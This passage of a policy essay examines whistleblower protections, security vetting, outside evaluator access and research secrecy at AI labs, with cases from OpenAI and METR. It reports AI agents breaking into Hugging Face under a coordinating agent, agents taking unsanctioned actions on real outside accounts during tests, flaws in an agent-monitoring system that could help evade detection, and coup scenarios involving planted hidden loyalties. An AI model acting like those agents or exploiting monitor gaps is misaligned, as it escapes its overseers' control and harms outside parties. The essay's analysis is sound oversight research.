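| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (still a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with power to act |

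SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than they look. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents reaching the internet in June 2026 could hardly have been confident that the risk was that large. She might have done better to report that the company was breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. If she worked on infrastructure rather than safety, the act's special protections might not cover her, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. The act does require the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel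 and to keep the person who used it informed.

The EU's directive covers the most people. It protects those who go public after the authorities fail to act within a set time, or when the danger is imminent, but it does not override national rules on classified information. An employee in San Francisco can use the EU's reporting tool, but if her employer fires her for it, she probably cannot challenge the firing in a European court.

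The American bill would be the strongest protection for most staff of US labs. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read those words as requiring a catastrophe. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back and twice her lost pay. Nondisclosure agreements and arbitration clauses could not take these rights away.

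Gitau and colleagues find several gaps in the bill. The phrase about failing to respond appropriately would let a company cite any response, even a feeble one, as a defense. The bill does not cover an outside evaluator's employee who discovers that a lab has misreported test results, because she is neither employed by the lab nor self-employed. It also does not mention immigration status, so engineers on work visas would still have a strong reason not to report.

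The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to a committee when Grassley introduced it, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill, but the full Senate had not. Congress could also act through the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office that has its own section on AI whistleblowers. That draft would also block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so it might weaken SB 53 while adding federal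 protection.

Even under a strong whistleblower law, it would be hard to prove that a firing was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders have no way to tell who is right.

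### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story in The Information, wrote that the company had fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said that after a major security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, who pressed management about it. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning that called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

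He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He said sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claims that a company lawyer had asked him about his team's loyalty and that he was told the memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning".

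OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but a spokeswoman told the *New York Times* the following month that raising security concerns had not led to his dismissal. She also said the company had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined. Her timeline conflicts with his unless they were talking about different incidents.

Neither the memo nor the brainstorming document is public, so it is hard to judge who is right. Even if his account is entirely true, he did two different things. Taking a security warning to the board is whistleblowing through about the most responsible channel a company has. Sending an internal document to outsiders without clear permission may well be a leak, though apparently a minor one. A company that resents an employee's warning can fire him for sharing a document and truthfully say that he broke a rule.

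The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably have helped him with the memo, since he was reporting a danger to national security to people with the power to act on it. He would have had to show only that the memo contributed to his dismissal, so the remark he attributes to OpenAI would be strong evidence if he could prove it was made. The act would not have covered the brainstorming document.

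Aschenbrenner later argued for clearances and tighter secrecy. These might have given his memo a better reception, but they would also have made it easier to fire him over the other document. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 over a similar dispute about sensitive information.

### Making vetting compatible with reporting

Supporters of vetting reply that it need not silence anyone. Vetting determines who gets access to secrets, while whistleblower law determines where those people may report what they find, so a lab can vet strictly and still give staff generous rights to report. Good reporting channels may even improve security. DeVine argues that people in intelligence agencies who trust the official process are more likely to use it and less likely to take classified material elsewhere. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Better protection might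 not have changed Snowden's mind, since by his own account he took his last job to collect evidence.

The reply works only if cleared staff have someone they can tell. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees can receive classified information. For a company's own secrets, the recipient needs enough technical knowledge to understand a warning about model training, and a state attorney general may lack that knowledge. The recipient also needs a duty to keep the details confidential. The employee needs a lawyer who is allowed to see the evidence. Mark Zaid represented the officer behind the 2019 complaint, and in March 2025 the president ordered agencies to revoke Zaid's clearance too. A judge temporarily blocked the revocation that December.

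A whistleblower also needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the company. If managers can withdraw her access and then decide whether they did so fairly, an anonymous hotline won't reassure her much. The external panel for intelligence employees is a reasonable model, except that agencies can ignore its findings. Congress could make only the panel's findings on retaliation binding and leave agencies to judge whom they trust. To decide whether an agency retaliated, the panel can compare how it treated other people with similar security concerns, such as use of a flash drive or relatives abroad, without predicting whether anyone will become a spy.

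Employers fairly object that a thief could file a safety complaint to protect himself. This objection is strongest against a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. An employee caught copying files could then report a safety problem the next morning, and the lab would have to prove that his dismissal was unrelated to the report. A lab with good security logs should be able to prove this. In the meantime, it could cut off his access to weights and secret methods but keep paying him. The 2014 law already lets government employees keep their employment status while they appeal a clearance decision that they consider a reprisal.

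Finally, secrecy must not cover misconduct. The executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify something to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment. Officials have sometimes done so anyway, but employees can at least cite the rule. Companies have no such general rule, and a confidentiality agreement can easily cover a timeline of ignored warnings. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to forbid AI companies to use such agreements to discourage reports, just as securities regulators already forbid their use to discourage reports to the regulators. The federal government may be moving the other way with its own staff. Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that in September 2026 the administration was considering a large expansion of nondisclosure agreements at federal agencies.

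It is harder to decide whether to protect people who go to the press after other channels fail. The American bill does not protect them, although the 2024 open letter asked for this and the EU does so in some cases. One argument for protection is that regulators can be slow or captured by the industry. The arguments against it are that nobody can take back a training method once a newspaper has printed it, and that the employee may be wrong about the danger. As a compromise, the law could protect Dr. Lin if she gave a journalist the five pages about ignored warnings after the attorney general had done nothing for several months, but not if she included the page on training.

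## Outside scrutiny and the people allowed to see inside

Unlike whistleblowers, who usually contact outsiders against their employer's wishes, outside evaluators have the company's permission to look inside. They can check its claims about its models before anyone feels compelled to report concerns to the attorney general.

Without outsiders who can see inside AI companies, the public depends on what the companies choose to publish, which is fairly little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a group led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models' data, computing power, risks and uses. In the 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged about 40, compared with 58 a year earlier. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The researchers had revised their questions, so the drop may overstate how much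 more secretive the companies became. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though IBM has no lead at the frontier to protect. The index also gives credit for disclosures without testing whether they are true, which would require someone to look inside the companies.

### What evaluators need to see

An evaluator who tests only the public version of a model often can't tell whether the model is unable to do something dangerous or a filter stopped it. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with fewer safeguards. METR needed one even to study the records of the Hugging Face attack, because the filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with analyzing so much hacking, and OpenAI switched the filters off for the investigators. With this kind of access, the weights stay on the company's servers, but anyone who took over the evaluator's account would have a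 powerful hacking tool.

Logs record what a model did in real use, including behavior no test would have prompted. An evaluator needs a lot of them. On their first two visits, METR's team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 more (some of them duplicates) that it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators learned only during that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent that had been coordinating the work of hundreds of others. But logs also contain the model's raw reasoning, which a competitor could train its own model to imitate.

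Internal documents show whether a company followed its own rules, because they record details such as who approved a test and what the board heard about it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover these questions. The documents also often contain product plans and training details, and they are easy to copy and pass on.

Frank conversations can explain things that aren't in any document. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. One mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents took assignments from strangers on a message board. A remark like that could help another lab avoid the same problem, but it also hints at how OpenAI trains its models, and lawyers can't redact it in advance as they could a written report.

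A lab that gives an evaluator all of this takes a risk, and usually nothing obliges it to, so the evaluator depends on the lab's goodwill. METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It was unusually open about the pressure, acknowledging in a footnote that a report on one incident could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next. It said this concern had affected its judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

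The agreed scope probably mattered more than the redactions. A day before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the proposal's main aim as finding the "motives" behind an agent's behavior. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning, but not how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. When members of Congress later asked OpenAI about the incident, the company pointed them to METR's report among other material, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026).

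A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. That is a good standard, but the board has the legal power to demand evidence, which METR lacks. METR's only alternative was to decline to investigate, which would have left the public with only the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved.

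### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three had also helped start a 2025 position paper arguing that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

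The trouble seems to have begun on September 1, when The Information published an article about a technique that was said to improve the performance of OpenAI's new Astra model while making its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI set out to find the source of the leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. That month, its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

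Greenblatt was one of the three investigators who had worked at OpenAI's offices that summer. In August, the company gave him access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A month later, it was searching its employees' phones to find out what they had told him. These actions are consistent, since access to records of one incident doesn't entitle anyone to hear about the design of the next model. But an evaluator and an employee who have spent weeks discussing why a model misbehaved may find it hard to separate the two subjects.

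OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. OpenAI also did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident when it answered Forlini's questions (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The *Journal* later reported that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their chats with Greenblatt. By OpenAI's account, Signal was not an approved app, but the company also had other grounds for dismissing them (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over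 Outside Audits*, 2026).

Each researcher gives a different explanation. Korbak says the head of safety told him, verbally and not in writing, that the company no longer trusted him and was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. After the conversation, a guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and later asked the IT department to end this access, but it did not. The executive's messages arrived mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

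Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment not to build models that people cannot monitor. He says that board members and top executives knew about this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which according to the OpenAI Foundation governs safety and security practices across the company. They denied being the source for The Information and pointed out that its article had damaged their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, to stop making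 frontier models harder to monitor, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to end or narrow its work with METR.

All three may be telling the truth, and OpenAI may still have had grounds to dismiss at least one of them. A company looking for a leak can't check what was sent in disappearing messages, and by using them the researchers deleted what might have been their best defense. But if Wang's account is accurate, her case was mostly a failure of OpenAI's access control and has little to do with the other two. Firing three people on the same day for apparently different conduct makes it easy for their colleagues to suspect that OpenAI had some other reason for dismissing all three.

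OpenAI calls the policies they broke "clear". Korbak and colleagues write that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". Both could be right if the company had a general rule against sharing sensitive information but let staff make informal exceptions for evaluators. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a document he said people at OpenAI shared with outsiders all the time. Informal exceptions don't protect the employees who rely on them, because a manager can stop recognizing an exception whenever an employee becomes inconvenient.

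Balesni's work shows why a better-written rule would not remove the difficulty. Companies can't agree to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning without telling each other something about which designs do that. The safety finding here is largely the same information as the algorithmic secret. Someone senior has to decide how much to share, and the employee would be much safer with that decision in writing.

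OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the policies, or any harm that resulted. It is also not publicly known whether Greenblatt received any design details, who The Information's source was, or what prompted a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. The evidence does not show who was right, but Korbak got a conversation rather than the written reasons that someone who loses a government clearance receives.

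The effect on outside scrutiny is also still uncertain. On September 12, between the leak and the firings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. EconoTimes reported that, as of October 23, the company said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. Even if the contracts grant broad access, the next employee an evaluator questions will probably remember what happened to METR's last contact. METR learned from a conversation that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate, and a more nervous researcher might not have mentioned it.

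### A small circle with one loyalty

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, made the broader case against closed development in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. He argues that a lab whose AI has begun to do AI research may prefer to use its best systems internally and say little about them, both to keep its lead and to avoid interference. Only a small group would then know what the systems could do. That group would have to decide whether they were safe while racing against competitors, with few specialists to consult and nobody outside to point out a mistake.

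Kokotajlo also makes the moral argument that the people such a system might endanger, or whose governments it might make irrelevant, would have had no chance to object. He wants the public to know what the most advanced systems can do, what goals their developers are training them to have, and why the developers think the systems are safe. He does not ask labs to publish their weights.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group might misuse its position. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader no longer has to persuade them. The report discusses three ways such a coup could happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him or her. Somebody inside a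 lab could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others later rely on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities, such as hacking or planning, that make seizing power much easier.

Vetting could make both problems worse, because it determines who is allowed inside. SEAD 4, the government's clearance guidelines, tests allegiance to the United States, not to any president or chief executive. But the guidelines are broad enough that an official can use them to build a compliant staff, much as Oppenheimer's enemies used a security review to remove a critic. Even an honest process may favor people who don't make trouble.

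A simple calculation shows how quickly a check of this kind weakens. Suppose each person who knows about a serious abuse would report it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Among *n* people, the chance that at least one reports it is

**1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ***

If each person's chance of speaking up, *q*, is 1%, a group of a thousand will almost certainly include someone who does. In a group of 50, the chance is only 39%. If screening also halves *q* by keeping out the people most likely to object, the chance falls to 22%. The real chance is probably lower in each case, since people in a small group tend to be afraid of the same things.

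This is a strong argument against keeping a model's existence and abilities secret, but a weak one against guarding its weights. Fifty people could control the weights while thousands of employees and several outside organizations knew what the model could do and what its developers had instructed it to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want strict information security, because someone who can secretly alter a model can plant a hidden loyalty in it. They also want labs to share information about capabilities and safeguards with several independent parties.

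Openness about capabilities can help rivals. A rival that learns an AI can automate research knows that the approach works and may spend more on copying it. Georgy Flyorov drew his 1942 inference from silence, but rivals can also draw inferences from announcements. This is a reason to delay some announcements, but not a good reason to tell nobody outside.

### Whether screening buys more access

Supporters of vetting can reply that screening would increase the number of informed outsiders rather than reduce it. A lab hides things from outsiders partly because they might leak them. If a check makes a leak less likely, the lab can show the same person more without running a greater risk.

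The argument works only where labs keep secrets because they fear leaks, as they often do with model weights and training methods. But OpenAI let three investigators read more than a thousand transcripts containing raw reasoning, and it relied on controlling the premises, the data and the final text. The topics it kept out of scope, such as the quality of its own investigation, would interest a critic much more than a spy, so giving METR's staff clearances would have done little to make OpenAI more willing to discuss them.

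Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access in September 2026. This has a clear advantage over METR's arrangement with OpenAI, where METR had expected to spend two days on site and needed two more invitations to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. Evaluators who already have access don't have to negotiate for it while the evidence is fresh, and they can notice a pattern before it leads to an incident.

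Permanent evaluators also come to resemble insiders, because over the years they learn how the company trains its models, while a visitor who stays six days learns about one event. The case for screening them is therefore stronger than the case for screening visitors. Still, the grant of access is only modest evidence that screening leads to access. METR's predecessor was testing Anthropic's models in 2023, so years of working together could explain the company's trust at least as well as a background check could. A better test will come when evaluators with this access want to publish something Anthropic would rather keep private.

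The UK AI Security Institute is a better test, because its staff are government-vetted civil servants and it has published results since 2024. According to its job advertisements, new staff must complete a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard before they start work. The institute strongly prefers people who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check, and some posts need a higher clearance. The baseline standard covers little more than a careful private employer would check, so the institute's example doesn't show that evaluators in general need deep investigations.

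The restrictions on what its staff may say are heavier. Under the Civil Service Code, they may not disclose official information without authorization, even after they leave. The Official Secrets Act makes some damaging disclosures a crime, such as those about defense or intelligence. The institute also withholds developers' confidential information, as well as details of its chemical and biological weapons tests that could help someone build such a weapon. When it published its first results in May 2024, it referred to the five models it had tested only by color, so readers learned that all five had weak safeguards but not which companies had built them.

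The institute has since become more willing to name models. On August 4, 2026, it disclosed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to an oversight letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). Vetted officials can evidently publish unwelcome findings, since this disclosure was awkward for OpenAI and more so for the institute, which was supposed to have its tests under control.

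The people best able to judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would really help an attacker often hold classified knowledge. The institute can consult them because its staff have security clearance, which METR probably can't do. But clearance makes no difference for most questions about how AI agents behave, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was far more detailed than anything the public would have learned from a classified briefing.

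The institute's weakness is that it belongs to a government department. That department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and ministers could decide that a finding is too sensitive to release. The institute began without legal power to demand access to a model, so like METR it has had to stay on good terms with developers. In the situation that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar most, where officials are part of the small circle, a government evaluator would be a poor safeguard, so an organization outside government would be worth having even if it saw less.

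### Who would screen the evaluators

Outside organizations already hold secrets that could do harm if they leaked. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found vulnerabilities in the older version it examined. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the version in use, which METR had not checked. Until a company fixes such flaws, an intruder or a misbehaving agent that obtained a list of them could use it to avoid detection.

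A small evaluator is also an attractive target because it may work with several labs, so a spy there could learn about all of them through one job. It probably can't afford a team of former intelligence officers either. It therefore seems reasonable to expect nonprofits to verify identities, call references, and look closely at the few people who handle the most sensitive material. Copying the clearance system, however, would be a mistake. If one person in a thousand is a spy, a nonprofit of 30 people has a 3% chance of employing one. A test as crude as the National Research Council's polygraph example would flag about five loyal employees, and dismissing them would cripple the organization.

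Good security can replace much of the screening. METR's investigators, for example, read the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. If a nonprofit never removes the records from the lab's offices, a thief can steal less from it, whoever its employees are.

Deciding who should do the checking is harder. If the lab does it, the lab can reject a persistent critic as a security risk, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether the risk was real. A government could do it with better information, but it would gain the same power over critics of its own AI projects. President Trump showed how a government might use that power when he ordered agencies to revoke the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers. An evaluator that checks its own staff avoids both problems, but the lab then has to trust the evaluator's checks.

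None of these checks would show that an evaluator is independent. An investigator who has many friends at OpenAI and hopes to work there may be discreet and still write a lenient report. Such ties are common because the field is small. Wang led a team at the UK institute before she returned to OpenAI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another evaluator. Paul Christiano, who founded the organization from which METR split off, has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Such people are useful because they understand both sides, but an evaluator whose staff come from the labs and may go back to them needs someone else to judge its conflicts of interest.

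That judgment should be separate from the security check, because security staff want someone who will keep quiet, while the public needs someone who will publish even when the company objects. Evaluators could disclose their funding and their employees' recent jobs and AI company shares, so that readers and regulators can judge for themselves. METR's statement about payment and free credits is a good start. A lab should still be able to turn away a particular investigator if it gives the evaluator its reasons in writing. If it turns away three in a row, the evaluator should be free to publish that.

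## Scientific exchange under secrecy

Outside evaluators can check what a lab says about its models, but a lab will only admit a few of them. Science usually depends on a much larger group of outsiders, who read published results, try to reproduce them, and report when they can't. A lab that reveals its methods only to vetted staff loses this scrutiny. How much that matters, and whether the secrecy makes anyone safer, depends on what the lab stops publishing.

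### The case for publishing

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) made a classic case for openness at a time when US officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. Most people call it the Corson report, after the panel's chair, the nuclear physicist Dale Corson. The panel argued that researchers build on each other's work faster when they can read it, and that review by the best experts anywhere catches logical errors, wrong paths and unsupported readings of data.

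Catching errors is probably the most important of these benefits for AI safety. The uranium workers at Oak Ridge could not have recognized the danger they were in, because the army had kept the relevant physics from them. Other labs know to check their tests for impossible tasks because OpenAI published what it found after the Hugging Face incident.

Openness probably also speeds up research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that companies that share ideas duplicate less of each other's work. He also notes the economists' counterargument that a company has less reason to pay for an idea if competitors can use it too. He concludes that a lab that chose to share more of its basic research would probably speed up the field, while a rule forcing every lab to share could speed it up or slow it down. In most sciences, faster progress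 would be a good reason to publish, but Bostrom doubts that this holds for the most advanced AI.

### The case for holding back

Bostrom worries most about the last stage of a race to build AI that surpasses people. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so more of them stay close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months after its system works to build and test the controls that make it safe. It could do this and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but it would fall behind with a two-month lead. If there are many competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls. Safety measures that make a system slower also put a developer at a greater disadvantage when the race is close.

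This is an argument against sharing code and methods, and possibly against revealing capabilities. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was plausibly good, because outsiders could then help with safety and supervise the developer's plans. He also saw one advantage in a close race, which would make it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI.

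*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether publishing a result helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. The paper responds to the dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. They said that malicious people would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easy it was. OpenAI released the full model that November.

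Shevlane and Dafoe think computer security is a poor guide to publishing AI research. Publishing a software flaw often favors defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches most users automatically. But in 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. AI-generated fake text seems closer to the master key case, because a software patch can't make readers harder to fool.

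In their framework for deciding whether to publish research, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would discover the result by themselves, and whether they could use it without much extra money and skill. They also ask whether defenders already know about the problem, whether a fix exists, and what it would cost to get everyone to adopt it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply a result but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group can say this, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

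### What newer models change

In 2017, Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He thought labs had to allow this because talented people wanted to build a reputation. By 2023, OpenAI was withholding most technical details of GPT-4, but it continued to attract strong researchers. High pay and access to the best models seem to have made up for some of the lost chances to publish.

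Copying a model from its description has also become far too expensive for two students. A published training method now mainly helps companies and states that already have the computers to use it. Publishing methods therefore gives little help to a lone criminal, which weakens the argument about misuse, but it helps close competitors the most, which strengthens Bostrom's argument about racing. Published weights, by contrast, help anyone who has the hardware to run the model.

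AI agents may let more people use a published result. In 2020, a paper without code was of little use to someone who couldn't program the method, but an agent can now often do the programming, which is a reason to publish less. Agents might also help rivals rediscover a method that a lab has withheld, in which case secrecy would protect it for less time. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The kind of harm has also changed, from the fake reviews people worried GPT-2 would write to the break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents in 2026. The comparison with computer security fits hacking better than fake text, because defenders can patch the software under attack. They can also use openly released models, as Hugging Face did during the intrusion. The comparison still fits badly for the safeguards inside a model, because a developer can block one trick for bypassing them but usually can't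 rule out similar ones. A published trick may therefore remain useful to attackers for a long time.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

Claims about how secrecy affects research often rest on guesses, such as Leo Szilard's that compartmentalization delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months. The best measurement comes from *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), which studies a wartime US government program that ordered inventors to keep their inventions secret.

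From July 1940, the Patent Office could forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, and it would not grant the patent while the order lasted. Violators risked prison and could not appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

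Gross identified 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret after the war. He measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the earlier ones. He couldn't directly compare secret patents with the rest, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret patents over one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year.

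He got around this by using the sudden end of the program. An inventor who applied in 1940 might have had to keep quiet for five years, but one who applied in 1945 only for a few months. Let *S* be the share of secret patents that later patents cited, and *N* the same share for other patents in the same technical class. The effect of a shorter period of secrecy is then roughly

**(*S*₁₉₄₅ − *N*₁₉₄₅) − (*S*₁₉₄₀ − *N*₁₉₄₀)**

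The subtraction corrects for the secret patents' greater importance, as long as officials chose them by the same standard throughout the war. Gross found little sign that the standard changed.

Across all patents, Gross found no clear effect. But among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The gap appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later, then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which other inventors caught up.

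Companies that received many secrecy orders in one technology were more likely to stop patenting in it. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without research contracts. Gross also searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

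Secrecy seems to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross traced 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents through other patents and Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents became more common relative to other new words only in 1945, and the rise was sudden. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but it is no evidence about espionage, because a spy's report to Moscow would not appear in scanned books.

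The orders took away these companies' patent rights as well as silencing them, so some may have left a field because they could no longer make money in it, whereas an AI lab still profits from a method it keeps secret. The loss of follow-on work by other companies is therefore more relevant to AI labs. Gross found no detectable loss among inventors with research contracts, who could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. They also had a government customer, which may explain the result instead, but secrecy might do less harm when a fairly large group of people can still talk, as the scientists could at the Los Alamos colloquium.

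### The American settlement for universities

The Corson panel examined cases in which the United States had lost militarily critical technology and found no documented loss that came directly from open scientific communication. It was confident that espionage, legal purchases of equipment and illegal trade had done more damage. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to the "security through secrecy" its critics wanted. Under this approach, a country protects itself by staying ahead, which takes vigorous and fairly open research.

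The panel did accept some limits. According to its recommendations, the government should restrict university research only if the technology meets all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use (civilian and military) and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
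- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If research met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the panel would have let the government bar citizens of certain countries from projects it funded. The funding agency would also have had 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but no power to order them. The panel worried more about practical know-how than about published papers, because a visiting scientist could spend months in a laboratory learning a manufacturing process that no article would teach.

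President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive applies to federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It leaves the results unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research. It should decide this before awarding the grant, so a university can find out whether the work will be secret before agreeing to do it.

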